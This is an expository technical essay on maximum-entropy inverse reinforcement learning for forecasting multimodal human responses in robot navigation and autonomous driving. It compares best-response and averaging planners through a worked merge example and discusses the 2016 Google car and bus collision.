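Two people who meet in a corridor can pass on either side. *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2012) models such encounters for use in robot navigation. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues) extends that model into a mixture with an explicit mode for each way of passing.

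Their model describes the joint path of everyone in the encounter, including the robot. Two joint paths belong to the same *homotopy class* if one can be bent gradually into the other without a collision. Passing on the left and passing on the right are therefore different classes. The probability of a joint path $\tau$ in class $\psi$ is

$$p(\tau)=P(\psi)\,p_\psi(\tau)=\frac{e^{\,v\cdot g(\psi)}}{\sum_{\psi'}e^{\,v\cdot g(\psi')}}\cdot\frac{e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z_\psi(w)} .$$

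The first factor is the probability of a class, or way of passing, and the second is the probability of a trajectory within that class. The trajectory features $f$ are travel time, acceleration, speed, closeness to other people and closeness to walls, and their weights $w$ are the same in every class. The class features $g$ are the side on which each pair passes, whether someone walks through the middle of a group, and the reward of the best trajectory in the class. The weight on the passing side lets the model learn a local custom. If both sides offer equally good trajectories but 60% of recorded pairs pass on the right, the fitted model assigns a probability of 60% to passing on the right.

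The group learns both sets of weights by feature matching, with the usual gradient of observed minus expected features. The expected trajectory features have no formula, so the group estimates them from random samples using Hybrid Monte Carlo, which moves from one trajectory to the next and uses the reward's gradient to stay in likely regions. A sampler that starts among trajectories passing on the left would almost never reach those passing on the right, because it would have to cross near-collisions, which have very low probability. The group therefore runs a separate sampler in each class, starting from the best trajectory there.

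In 2012, Kuderer and colleagues replaced the distribution in each class with its best trajectory when they computed the expected features. Real people walk less smoothly than the optimum, so this underestimated the features. According to Kretzschmar and colleagues, the fitted model then gave too much probability to very unlikely ways of passing. Reducing the distribution to its peaks can therefore make the fitted weights less accurate, even before a planner uses them.

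Kretzschmar and colleagues tested the model on two sets of recordings. In one, four people walked between numbered stations in a room for an hour while memorising newspaper articles, which gave 81 encounters. The other contains 71 encounters among three to five pedestrians outside a hotel. In five-fold cross-validation, the new model predicted positions over the next four seconds more accurately than the 2012 model and two standard crowd models. One of these, the social forces method, treats walkers as if forces pulled them towards goals and pushed them away from obstacles.

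Ten people then watched 40 animations each and judged whether the movements were human. They judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, compared with 68% of the new model's trajectories, 40% of the 2012 model's and 35% of the social forces model's. Sampling from a distribution probably helps, since real walkers vary from one run to the next.

The group also ran the model on a robotic wheelchair. When a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the robot had planned to use, the robot revised its forecast and took the other side. In a simulated comparison over ten scenarios, each planner replaced one of three recorded pedestrians. The model kept at least 0.34 metres from the other two and never had to stop. A planner that assumed constant velocities came within 0.16 metres when its safety margin was small, and with a large margin it was blocked in 60% of time steps. The comparison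 shows the value of expecting people to give way, but the recorded pedestrians were making room for a person, so it cannot show whether they would have done the same for a robot.

Sampling was too slow during navigation, so this robot still does not plan over the full distribution. It follows the most likely trajectory in the most likely class and replans five times a second. It keeps the best trajectory of each alternative class in memory so it can switch quickly, but it does not weigh the risk that the pedestrian will choose another side.

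The joint model also assumes that everyone cooperates towards a shared reward. Kretzschmar and colleagues consider this reasonable in an office but not in an evacuation. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018) drops this assumption for cars. Its model predicts how a human driver will respond to a given robot plan, using one distribution over decisions, such as merging in front or behind, and another over trajectories within each decision. The reward weights can differ between decisions, because a driver who drops behind may care more about comfort and less about speed.

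Sun and colleagues use Levine and Koltun's local likelihood to fit the trajectories within each decision. This likelihood leaves out all other peaks, but the distribution over decisions brings back the comparison between peaks, partly through the cost of the best trajectory under each decision. Because the model conditions on the robot's plan, it could supply the probabilities a planner needs to compute an expected cost.

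### Estimating the partition function from candidate trajectories

A single Gaussian around the demonstration measures only one peak, and its formula requires second derivatives that can be slow or unstable to compute. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, replace the integral for $Z$ with a sum over $K$ candidate trajectories:

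$$Z\approx\sum_{m=1}^{K}e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau_m)} .$$

The gradient is again the demonstration's features minus the average of the candidates' features, in which each candidate counts in proportion to $e^{w\cdot f(\tau_m)}$. Fitting changes only the weights $w$, so the program generates the candidates just once.

The choice of candidates matters because a mode missing from them gets no probability, however high its reward. Wu and colleagues generate collision-free paths and smooth them so that a car could follow them. For each path, they compute one fast speed profile for yielding and another for passing, then add variations around each, so the candidates include both orders of passing.

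The experiments used 233 recorded encounters in which a car merged into a roundabout, 150 for training and 83 for testing. All the methods in the table use the maximum-entropy model but estimate $Z$ differently. The first three share six hand-designed features, while the last learns its reward with a neural network.

| How the method estimates $Z$ | Mean error, familiar site | Mean error, new sites | Log likelihood, familiar site | Training time |
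|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate trajectories | 0.066 m | 0.072 m | −516 | 5 minutes |
| Laplace approximation | 0.14 m | 0.16 m | −595 | 90 minutes |
| Best trajectory only | 0.14 m | 0.17 m | −802 | 21 hours |
| Samples from a learned policy | 1.53 m | 4.69 m | −1,197 | 30 minutes |

Using only the best trajectory gives the lowest likelihood of the three methods with hand-designed features, which fits the experience with the 2012 pedestrian model. The likelihoods favour the first method somewhat, because Wu and colleagues scored every method against candidates from their own sampler. The mean errors do not have this bias, but they measure only the single best prediction. The neural network had very little training data, so its poor result is weak evidence about larger networks.

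### Searching a graph and refining the result

Candidate trajectories are harder to design for a robot arm with seven joints. Byravan, Montfort and colleagues point out in *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration* that a locally fitted reward explains the demonstrated movement near its own peak, but doesn't indicate which of the new peaks to start from when the obstacles move. Some of these peaks correspond to movements that people would find unacceptable.

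One solution is to choose the mode on a graph and work out the detailed movement afterwards. The program scatters 210,000 arm positions around the straight line from start to goal, most widely near the middle, and connects each to its 15 nearest neighbours. It finds the path through the graph closest to each demonstration and uses these paths to fit 95 feature weights by ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The backward pass can sum over all paths on the graph, so it includes every mode. A second maximum-entropy model, with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, turns a chosen path into a smooth movement.

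Four people demonstrated three tasks, 16 times each. On withheld demonstrations, the system succeeded in 90% of attempts to approach an object from the right and 88% from the left, but in only 66% of attempts to carry a can without spilling. Without the smoothing stage, the success rate for the can was 45%. Byravan and colleagues suspect the graph was too sparse to represent small tilts of the hand. The task was to imitate people's movements, so the results support the method of finding modes but do not test predictions of how people react.

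### Forecasting traffic with sampled plans

*GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division of labour to forecast traffic. A neural network reads the map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles and assigns a reward to each cell of a 25-by-25 grid around the target vehicle. Soft value iteration turns these rewards into a policy that, at each step, either moves to one of the eight neighbouring cells or stops. The system samples 600 routes from the policy, converts them to smooth trajectories, and groups these into six or ten modes. Another network adjusts the trajectories and scores each mode. The system multiplies this score by the mode's share of the samples to get the mode's probability.

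The main test used Argoverse, a collection of urban driving recordings. A forecaster receives two seconds of a recording and predicts the next three. The benchmark scores whichever of six forecasts has the endpoint closest to the true one, and adds a penalty of $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster assigned to that forecast. Lower scores are better. Wayformer, QCNet and SEPT are neural forecasters that do not infer a reward.

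| Forecaster | Endpoint error | Probability penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.162 m | 0.579 | 1.741 |
| GoIRL | 1.126 m | 0.569 | 1.695 |
| QCNet | 1.067 m | 0.626 | 1.693 |
| SEPT | 1.057 m | 0.625 | 1.682 |

GoIRL predicts position slightly less accurately than the two most accurate methods, but it gives its best forecast more probability. Giving all six forecasts equal probability would give a penalty of 0.694, so even GoIRL's forecasts leave it very uncertain which mode will occur. The sampled shares explain little of GoIRL's advantage. When Pei and colleagues removed them from a single version of the system, the penalty rose only from 0.623 to 0.631.

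For six-second forecasts on nuScenes, the best of GoIRL's five most likely trajectories was off by 0.86 metres on average, compared with 1.02 metres for the next-best system in the comparison and 1.45 for an earlier forecaster based on inverse reinforcement learning. Pei and colleagues also edited maps to make part of a junction undrivable. GoIRL's forecasts changed to avoid the closed part, while a supervised forecaster that also received drivable areas as input kept predicting routes through it. Defenders of reward models expect this kind of generalisation, but the evidence is limited to a few illustrated cases.

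These results show that a maximum-entropy model can produce competitive multimodal forecasts, but not that it can predict reactions to the robot, because GoIRL does not take the robot's plan as input. *Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, again samples routes from a learned reward and also predicts which grid cells other vehicles will occupy.

### When similar trajectories add up

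The exponential model favours modes that contain many similar trajectories, a weakness that a best-response planner avoids. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the problem to the model's origin in theories of choice among separate options, such as different products. Trajectories, however, form a continuum, and most have many near-copies.

Their correction divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

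$$p(\tau)\propto\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\int s(\tau,\tau')\,d\tau'},\qquad s(\tau,\tau')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|f(\tau)-f(\tau')\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The similarity $s$ is highest when two trajectories have the same features, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls as the features diverge. Suppose one route passes an obstacle on the left and three nearly identical routes pass on the right, all with equal reward. The exponential model gives the left route a probability of 25%. Under the correction, each route on the right has a total similarity of about 3 and the left route has 1, so the left side has a weight of $1$, the right side has $3\times\tfrac13$, and the left route's probability rises to about 50%.

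Bobu and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who chose a route across a grid. In the control condition there was one good route on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. Another 37 people saw two extra routes on the right. The exponential model predicted that the left's share would fall to 23%, while the corrected model predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the exponential model's prediction ($p<0.05$) but not from the corrected model's ($p=0.4$). The sample is small and choosing a drawn route is much simpler than driving, but the result supports the objection to the exponential model.

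The correction also changes what a robot learns from demonstrations. If a demonstrated trajectory has many similar alternatives, the exponential model gives it a low probability even under the right reward, so the robot learns too little from it. The robot also learns too much from a demonstration with few similar alternatives. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, the robot inferred the reward best when it assumed the model that had generated the demonstrations. Which model to use therefore depends on how people choose.

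Twelve people then guided a robot arm carrying a mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues repeated each inference with ten random sets of candidate trajectories to see how much the result varied. In the laptop task, the corrected model gave more consistent results with 10, 30 or 100 candidates, but with 300 or more there was no detectable difference. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the corrected model was less consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so these tests measure consistency and not accuracy.

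The result also depends on how the designers measure similarity. If $\sigma$ is very small, each trajectory resembles only itself, and if $\sigma$ is very large, all trajectories resemble one another equally. In both cases the correction cancels out, leaving the exponential model. Bobu and colleagues choose $\sigma$ automatically, by finding the value that best describes the distribution of the candidates' features. The features must also distinguish the modes, because if passing in front and dropping behind have the same features, the correction treats them as copies of one option.

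Another source of unequal probability can survive the correction. Suppose the best trajectories for passing in front and dropping behind have equal rewards, but dropping behind tolerates deviations four times as large in one action. The formula for $P_k$ then gives dropping behind 80%. If the possible trajectories are spread evenly over the features, each has about the same number of similar trajectories, and the correction leaves the 80% almost unchanged. Some extra probability for the more tolerant manoeuvre may be justified when drivers steer imprecisely, but drivers probably do not decide who goes first in this way.

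Kretzschmar and colleagues' mixture avoids both effects. Within each class they divide by $Z_\psi$, which grows with the number of good trajectories there, so having more of them does not make a class more probable. The probability of a class depends on its best trajectory and on features such as the side of passing. However, the designers must fit a second set of weights to recorded choices between modes.

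Wu and colleagues use a simpler remedy, inspired by Bobu and colleagues. They divide the feature space into bins and resample the candidates so each bin holds roughly the same number. In the roundabout encounters, resampling raised the log likelihood from −557 to −516, but the mean error of the best prediction rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres.

### The computing cost

Planning over the full distribution takes more computation than computing a single best response. $Z(x_0,u_R)$ depends on the robot's plan, so the planner must estimate it again for every plan it considers. It can reuse the same candidate human trajectories, but it must recompute their rewards. Schmerling and colleagues search 4,096 robot plans, so 100 candidate responses to each would require 409,600 rewards per planning cycle. Their system simulates about a quarter as many futures in 0.25 seconds. Evaluating a weighted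 sum of six features takes less computation than running a recurrent network, so the calculation looks feasible for two cars on a graphics card.

Crowds are harder because there are more combinations to consider. Five people form ten pairs, and if each pair can pass on either side, there are up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, before counting obstacles. Kretzschmar and colleagues reduce the number by considering only the shortest few routes for each person and only pairs who come close to each other. This assumes that the discarded combinations are unlikely. For safety, a planner would also have to check that they are not dangerous.

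Graphs have a similar problem, because the number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of joints or other state variables. Byravan and colleagues also have to build a new graph for each movement, which they describe as time-consuming. Pei and colleagues limit the computation by shrinking their grid from 100 by 100 cells to 25 by 25 and leaving finer detail to a neural network.

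## Where the single predicted outcome comes from

A best-response planner predicts one reply to each robot plan. Schmerling and colleagues describe its use of a learned reward in a Stackelberg game as "a unimodal assumption on interaction outcome". Four parts of this method could make the planner miss a second possible outcome, and each would need a different fix: the exponential model of the driver, the local approximation used to fit the model's weights, the use of a best response in place of the distribution, and the gradient search that computes the best response.

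### Two modes from two features

Suppose the two cars in the lane swap are level. Let $d$ be how far ahead of the robot car the driver will be at the end of the plan, in car lengths, with negative values for behind. Give the driver the reward

$$R_H(d)=-\tfrac12 k\,d^2-B\,e^{-d^2/2}.$$

The first term penalises the change of speed needed to leave the present position. The second is a Gaussian penalty for closeness, like the one in Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 planner. The reward's slope is zero at $d=0$ and wherever $e^{-d^2/2}=k/B$. With $k=1$ and $B=4$, the second condition gives $d\approx\pm1.67$, so the reward has one peak for going ahead and another for dropping behind. The reward is about $-2.39$ at both peaks and $-4$ for staying level, so the exponential model makes each peak about five times as likely as staying level.

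Two ordinary features are therefore enough to produce two modes, and the exponential model does not remove either of them. However, the number of modes depends on the fitted weights. If $B$ is no larger than $k$, the driver dislikes changing speed more than being close to the other car, and the only peak is at $d=0$.

Schmerling and colleagues list as an advantage of their network that it makes no assumption about whether people prefer one outcome or are indifferent. A reward model does make such an assumption, because the difference in reward between the peaks, together with their shapes, determines the odds of each outcome. Those odds may be wrong, but the distribution includes both outcomes.

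### What local fitting learns about the other mode

A third feature can be added to the example, equal to 1 when the driver ends up ahead and 0 when they end up behind, with a smooth rise between $d=-1$ and $d=1$. Its weight $a$ sets the difference in reward between the two peaks without changing their shapes. If 60 of 100 recorded drivers dropped behind and 40 went ahead, the exact maximum-entropy fit matches the predicted share of drivers going ahead to the recorded 40% by setting $a=\log(40/60)\approx-0.4$.

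Levine and Koltun's Laplace likelihood depends only on the gradient and Hessian at each demonstration. The new feature is flat around both peaks, so it adds nothing to the gradient or Hessian there. The likelihood is the same for every value of $a$, and it would also be the same if 95 drivers had dropped behind and 5 had gone ahead. Levine and Koltun interpret the approximation as an assumption that the demonstrator improves a plan locally instead of comparing all possible plans. Under that assumption, a driver's choice to drop behind gives no information about how good going ahead would have been.

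Most features vary near the peaks. The weight on speed, for example, affects where each driver ends up as well as which order of passing scores higher. Local fitting can estimate such a weight from the details of the driving and then extrapolate to the relative height of the peaks. This can work well, as it did in Levine and Koltun's test on movement across a plane. But they judged each fitted reward by the best overall path it produced from 32 new starting points. That does not measure whether the model predicts how often people choose the second-best path.

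The Laplace approximation therefore makes the odds between outcomes unreliable, but it doesn't force a planner to predict only one, since it doesn't restrict how the learned reward weights are used afterwards. Fixing the 2016 planner by averaging over modes would rely on those odds, so the reward would have to be refitted with a method that compares the modes, such as Wu and colleagues' candidate trajectories or Sun and colleagues' distribution over decisions.

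### Merging in front of a driver who will probably yield

Now suppose the odds are right. If the robot car merges, yielding has a reward 0.4 higher than going for the driver, and the two peaks have the same shape. The probability of yielding is

$$P(\text{yield})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4}}\approx0.60,$$

which leaves about 0.40 for going. Merging earns the robot 10 if the driver yields and costs it 100 if the driver does not. Waiting earns 0.

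The best-response planner replaces the distribution with its highest peak. It predicts that the driver will yield, compares 10 with 0, and merges. A planner that averages over both responses computes

$$0.60\times10-0.40\times100\approx-34$$

and waits. Merging breaks even when the odds of yielding are ten to one, the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. That is a probability of about 0.91, or a reward gap of $\log 10\approx2.3$.

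| Reward gap in favour of yielding | Probability of yielding | Expected value of merging | Best-response planner | Averaging planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.40 | −56 | waits | waits |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | −34 | merges | waits |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | −20 | merges | waits |
| 2.3 | 0.91 | 0 | merges | indifferent |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | +8 | merges | merges |

The two planners disagree whenever the gap is between 0 and 2.3. Outside that range, discarding the less likely response does not change the decision. A best-response planner can therefore do well when one reply is clearly better for the driver and still be dangerous when the replies are almost equally good.

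A ratio of ten to one is not unreasonably large. In the cost function of Schmerling and colleagues, spending a tenth of a second five metres from the other car in the same lane adds 4,250, while being a metre further from the target lane adds at most 500 over the same time.

Best-response planning can also be too cautious. If a failed merge has a reward of only −5, because the robot just has to brake and try again, merging breaks even when the driver yields with probability one third. With a reward gap of −0.4, the driver yields 40% of the time, so merging has an expected reward of about +1. The best-response planner still waits, because it predicts that the driver will go.

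The best response also does not depend on the overall size of the weights, which reflects how consistently drivers choose. Doubling all the weights raises the gap from 0.4 to 0.8 and the probability of yielding from 0.60 to 0.69. The averaging planner takes this change into account, but the best-response planner merges in both cases.

### The peak nearest the starting point

In the 2016 planner, a gradient search computes the driver's reply, and an outer search uses the influence gradient to improve the robot's plan. Sadigh notes that the driver's reply is "technically the outcome of a global optimization", but the planner computes it with a local search. That search can therefore stop at any local maximum, even if it is not the highest.

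In the example with $d$, when $a=-0.4$, the peak for dropping behind is higher than the peak for going ahead. A search that starts with the driver a fifth of a car length ahead and climbs steadily still ends at the peak for going ahead, so the response it returns as the driver's best is not the best one. If the search starts with the driver a fifth of a car length behind, it ends at the peak for dropping behind. With the payoffs above, the planner would wait in the first case and merge in the second, though the driver's preferences are the same in both.

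Starting the search from several places fixes this fault, but a best-response planner still discards one outcome. Even after finding both peaks, it keeps only the higher one and still merges at a gap of 0.4. It could keep both and weight them by their probabilities, but it would then have to score the robot's plan against two replies instead of one.

Planning the robot's own actions raises the same difficulty, because going first and going second are usually separate peaks of its reward. Schmerling and colleagues warn that when outcomes are multimodal, a gradient search may stop at a poor solution unless it is combined with a broader search. They score every action sequence in a fixed list, which avoids the problem but limits the robot to coarse actions.

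### A longer game with a noisy driver

Three of the four designers of the 2016 planner later helped revise it. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) argue in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* that the earlier approach wrongly treats the driver as a pure follower, who knows the robot's future trajectory, accepts it as fixed and adjusts to it. They instead combine a long-horizon game that uses simple physics with a short-horizon plan that uses detailed physics.

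The long game covers five seconds in steps of half a second. At each step the robot acts, and a Boltzmann-rational driver responds to that action:

$$P(u_H\mid x,u_R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_H(x,u_R,u_H)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q_H(x,u_R,u')}} .$$

Here $Q_H$ is the driver's reward for the step plus what they can expect afterwards, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The robot averages over the driver's possible actions and picks its own best action:

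$$Q_R(x,u_R)=\sum_{u_H}P(u_H\mid x,u_R)\,\big[r_R(x,u_R,u_H)+V_R(x')\big],\qquad V_R(x)=\max_{u_R}Q_R(x,u_R).$$

The calculation works backwards from the last step. In this game the driver knows the current state and the robot's current action, but not a plan for the next several seconds. Either party can change course at the next step.

A detailed model of two cars needs eight state variables, too many for a grid. Fisac and colleagues cut them to three: the distance between the cars along the road, the robot's sideways position, and the difference in speed. This version has 73,831 grid points but assumes that the driver stays in the left lane. A second version adds the driver's sideways position and has 226,800 points. They computed the tables for both versions in advance.

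The short plan covers half a second in five steps. Like the 2016 planner, it predicts a single response from the driver, but it adds $V_R$ at the end to estimate the value of the resulting position. The planner therefore averages over responses in the long game and uses a best response only for the next half-second.

The tests took place on a simulated two-lane highway. The robot was programmed to favour the left lane and a position ahead of the driver, and its target speed was slightly higher than the driver's. Fisac and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as successful if the robot overtook where necessary and finished in the left lane in front of the driver.

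| Starting position of the robot | Short plan only | Long game, driver stays in left lane | Long game, driver may change lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, in the right lane | Merges slowly | Merges quickly | Merges quickly |
| Behind, in the right lane | Overtakes but does not merge | Overtakes and merges | Overtakes and merges |
| Behind, in the same lane | Accelerates, then brakes and stays behind | Changes lanes, overtakes and returns | Closes in from behind, then overtakes on whichever side is free |

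The last entry is most relevant to predicting several outcomes. The robot first drives up behind the driver, because the driver has a reason to move over in the game. If the driver moves over, the robot passes in the left lane. If not, the robot changes lanes itself. A best-response plan contains only one of these continuations.

Success here means achieving what the robot is rewarded for. One of the successful cars reached 39.94 metres per second, almost 5 above its target speed, and another succeeded by tailgating. In these results, the longer game makes the planner more capable, but considerate driving would need other terms in the reward.

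### What the driver knows

The long-horizon game might help only because it looks further ahead or steers the search away from poor local optima. To test this, Fisac and colleagues extended the short plan to two seconds and started the search from several combinations of trajectories, with each car steering fully left, fully right or straight. This version was too slow for real driving, and a horizon beyond two seconds was not feasible even for analysis. In the overtaking scenario, it failed from every start, with or without the influence term. The robot accelerated, predicting that the driver would accommodate its higher speed, but the driver sped up and the robot stayed behind.

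The planner still failed when given more starting points, so local search is not its only problem. Fisac and colleagues conclude that it fails because it makes a wrong assumption about what the driver knows. This run is weak support for that conclusion, because their simulated driver did know the robot's plan, as the planner assumed. Two seconds may be too short for overtaking, which requires two lane changes with a pass in between, and they take a typical lane change to last 1.5 seconds.

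In a second, more informative run, the simulated driver kept to a constant 24 metres per second and did not react to the robot. The robot braked abruptly to avoid a collision and stayed behind, and at every time step it predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second. The planner computed how a driver who knew its plan would make room, and it kept predicting that response even though the simulated driver never made room. A driver who never reacts also departs from the model in other ways, so ignorance of the plan is only part of the mismatch.

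The influence term caused the most serious failure. When Fisac and colleagues put it back into the short plan, both versions with the long game tried to merge before they had passed the driver, and collided. One version was similarly aggressive when overtaking, and in other situations the term changed nothing. They therefore left it out of their main tests. Their planner holds the driver's reply fixed while it improves the robot's plan, then recomputes the reply and repeats. They attribute the collision to the planner relying too heavily on the driver to make way in advance. But the simulated driver could predict the robot's next half-second, which is as far as the short plan reaches, so part of the error may have another source, perhaps the assumption that the driver also weighs the long-term value of each position.

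Together, the runs suggest that a planner needs not only a good search but also a plausible account of what the driver knows, which matters more as plans get longer.

Fisac and colleagues also varied the inverse temperature in the overtaking scenario. At $\beta=1$ the robot overtook, and below 0.3 it stayed behind, because an unpredictable driver was more likely to cause a collision. The merge example shows the same effect. Suppose yielding is worth 4 more to the driver than going. At $\beta=1$ the driver yields with probability 0.98, and merging is worth +8 to the robot. At $\beta=0.3$ the gap scaled by $\beta$ is 1.2, so the probability falls to 0.77 and merging is worth about −15. A planner that assumes the driver will choose the best response would merge at either value.

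All of these runs used a simulated driver, itself a simple trajectory optimiser, and Fisac and colleagues describe individual scenarios without giving success rates. The failures are still informative, because there is little reason to expect a planner that collides with a driver much like its own model to do better with people. The successes are weaker evidence, because real drivers may not respond as the simulated one did.

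### The Google car and the bus

Schmerling and colleagues cite a 2016 accident to show that planning for one outcome can be dangerous. On 14 February, a self-driving Google car hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Google filed a report with state regulators on 23 February, according to *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (Insurance Journal, 2016). *Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus* (Crowe, 2016) quotes Google's description of the accident.

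The car, a Lexus, was in the far right lane of El Camino Real and signalled a right turn at a red light. It moved to the right side of the lane to pass stopped traffic, but had to stop because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. When the light turned green, a few cars went past. The Lexus then began to move back towards the centre of the lane while a bus approached from behind. The test driver saw the bus in the mirror but believed it would stop or slow down. About three seconds later the Lexus, moving at under 2 miles per hour, touched the side of the bus, which was moving at about 15. Pritchard (2016) reported in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* that nobody was hurt and that the accident report did not address fault.

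According to Google's own account, Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the car had detected the bus, but its software predicted that the bus would yield because the car was in front. Google accepted some responsibility, ran thousands of variations of the incident in simulation, and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

The accident is a real case of the error in the merge example. A car moved into a space that would be free only if another driver gave way, and that driver did not. The accident also shows that people make the same error, since the test driver also expected the other driver to give way and did not intervene.

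The accident is not evidence against maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning or the 2016 planner in particular. Neither the accident report nor Google's account describes the planning method, so they don't establish whether the car inferred a reward, computed a best response, or considered only one outcome. A planner that averaged correctly over outcomes but gave yielding a probability of 95% would also have moved out, since merging in the example would appear to be worth $+4.5$. If the true probability was 60%, merging was actually worth $-34$. Google's remedy, a lower expectation that large vehicles will yield, would help with either kind of planner. The accident supports a warning about misplaced confidence in other drivers, and averaging over outcomes protects against that only if the probabilities are about right.

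### Whether replanning corrects the forecast

A defender of best-response planning can reply that under model predictive control the robot never carries out a whole plan. If the driver does not yield, the robot replans with the driver still alongside and can back off. On this view, the robot relies on a single prediction for only a fraction of a second, and tracking every alternative wastes computation.

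The merge example shows when this works. Suppose the robot can begin to merge, see what the driver does, and abort at a cost of 2. If aborting always succeeds, beginning the merge is worth about

$$0.60\times10-0.40\times2\approx5.2,$$

which is better than waiting. The figure of −34 assumed that the robot would go through with the merge whatever happened, so an averaging planner that ignores its own later choices is too pessimistic. If aborting succeeds only some of the time, beginning the merge is worthwhile as long as it succeeds in at least 87% of the cases where the driver does not yield. A slow drift towards the lane marking probably meets that condition, but a late swerve into a closing gap probably doesn't.

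Replanning also helps only if new observations change the prediction. In the run with the constant-speed driver, the robot replanned at every step and made the same wrong forecast each time. It avoided a collision by braking hard, so in that case the error slowed the robot and made the ride less comfortable. An optimistic forecast can also persist through replanning. As the robot moves into the lane, not yielding becomes more dangerous for the driver, so the modelled reward gap in favour of yielding grows. If the gap grows from 0.4 to 3, the modelled probability of yielding rises from 60% to 95%, although a driver who has not noticed the robot is no more likely to brake than before. At 95%, even a planner that averages over the possible outcomes would keep moving into the lane.

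The bus accident is consistent with this concern, but confirming the link would require data on how the car's forecast changed. Three seconds passed between the test driver's judgement and the contact, enough time for ten plans at the rate Schmerling and colleagues use. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, told Pritchard that "there was some momentum involved". But a car moving at 2 miles per hour can stop within about 15 centimetres under moderate braking, so physical momentum was probably a smaller obstacle than recognising in time that the bus would not slow down.

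Schmerling and colleagues' trials with human drivers offer some support for replanning, since the robot stopped trying to go first when a driver kept accelerating. The trials are poor evidence that averaging was necessary. In one decision, the robot waited because a penalty on hard braking and acceleration made both alternatives score worse. A best-response planner with the same penalty might also have waited.

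Mustafa and colleagues' simulations test this more directly, because every version of their planner used model predictive control. In a small number of runs, the version that predicted only the most likely response collided more often than the one that sampled several, so replanning evidently did not remove all the risk of relying on a single forecast.

The long game of Fisac and colleagues includes replanning in the calculation. Because $V_R$ takes a new maximum at each later state, the value of beginning a merge includes the option of abandoning it and the risk that it will be too late to do so. This removes the excessive pessimism of a fixed plan without assuming that the driver will cooperate. The game still predicts the driver's behavior from the current state alone, so if the driver has half a second to brake and doesn't, that affects the forecast only through the cars' positions and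 speeds.

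## Whether the model can take account of history

Schmerling and colleagues object that a reward-based model of a driver is Markovian, so its forecasts cannot depend on what happened earlier in the encounter. A few lines of algebra show that this is true of a model with fixed reward weights, and also show which assumptions a designer can change.

### Why the past cancels

Hold the robot's plan fixed, and let $x_s$ and $u_s$ be the state and the driver's action at step $s$. Ziebart and colleagues define a trajectory's reward as a sum over its steps, so the model gives a sequence of $T$ actions the probability

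$$P(u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}\mid x_0)=\frac{1}{Z_T(x_0)}\exp\Big(\sum_{s=0}^{T-1}r(x_s,u_s)\Big).$$

Suppose the driver has already taken the first $t$ actions. Write $A$ for the reward collected so far and $B$ for the reward of the remaining actions. The probability of the remaining actions is the probability of the whole sequence divided by the total probability of all sequences with the same beginning:

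$$P(u_t,\dots,u_{T-1}\mid x_0,u_0,\dots,u_{t-1})=\frac{e^{A}e^{B}}{\sum_{B'}e^{A}e^{B'}}=\frac{e^{B}}{Z_{T-t}(x_t)},$$

where $B'$ runs over the rewards of all possible continuations. The factor $e^A$ cancels. Because the dynamics are deterministic, the early actions lead to one present state $x_t$, and the forecast depends only on that state, the robot's remaining plan and the number of steps left. Under model predictive control, each new plan has the same length, so even the time left makes no difference. Maximum causal entropy leads to the same conclusion when outcomes are random, since soft value iteration computes each action's probability from the current state and the time left.

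In the lane swap, two drivers can be level with the robot car and travelling at the same speed but have different histories. One has just drawn alongside. The other has been there for three seconds, during which the robot edged towards the lane marking twice and the driver did not slow down. The model gives both drivers the same probability of yielding if the robot now edges towards the marking. A passenger in the robot car would probably think the second driver less likely to yield, because that driver either has not noticed the robot or does not mean to let it in.

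The physical state reflects some history, since a driver who braked a moment ago is now travelling more slowly, but it does not show that a driver failed to react.

### Adding the past to the state

Schmerling and colleagues concede that "some form of state augmentation" would lift the restriction. The simplest form is a count $n$ of the nudges the driver has ignored. A negatively weighted feature that multiplies $n$ by the driver's braking makes braking less likely for a driver who has ignored the robot before. The cancellation proof still applies, but the two drivers are now in different states.

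A counter jumps from one value to the next, which Levine and Koltun's fitting method cannot handle. A running average avoids the jump:

$$m_{t+1}=0.9\,m_t+0.1\,q_t ,$$

where $q_t$ measures how far the robot is intruding while the driver keeps their speed. With steps of a tenth of a second, an intrusion from one second ago counts about a third as much as a present one.

A full record of the past enlarges the grid far more than one such number does. A counter with the values 0, 1 and 2 triples the lane swap's grid of $10^{16}$ states. To store the last second in full, the software would need both cars' accelerations, along and across the road, at each of ten steps. These 40 extra numbers, at 100 levels each, would enlarge the grid to $10^{96}$ states. Methods that sample candidate trajectories avoid this growth because they need no grid, but their designers still have to guess which aspects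 of the past matter and find enough recordings to fit a weight for each.

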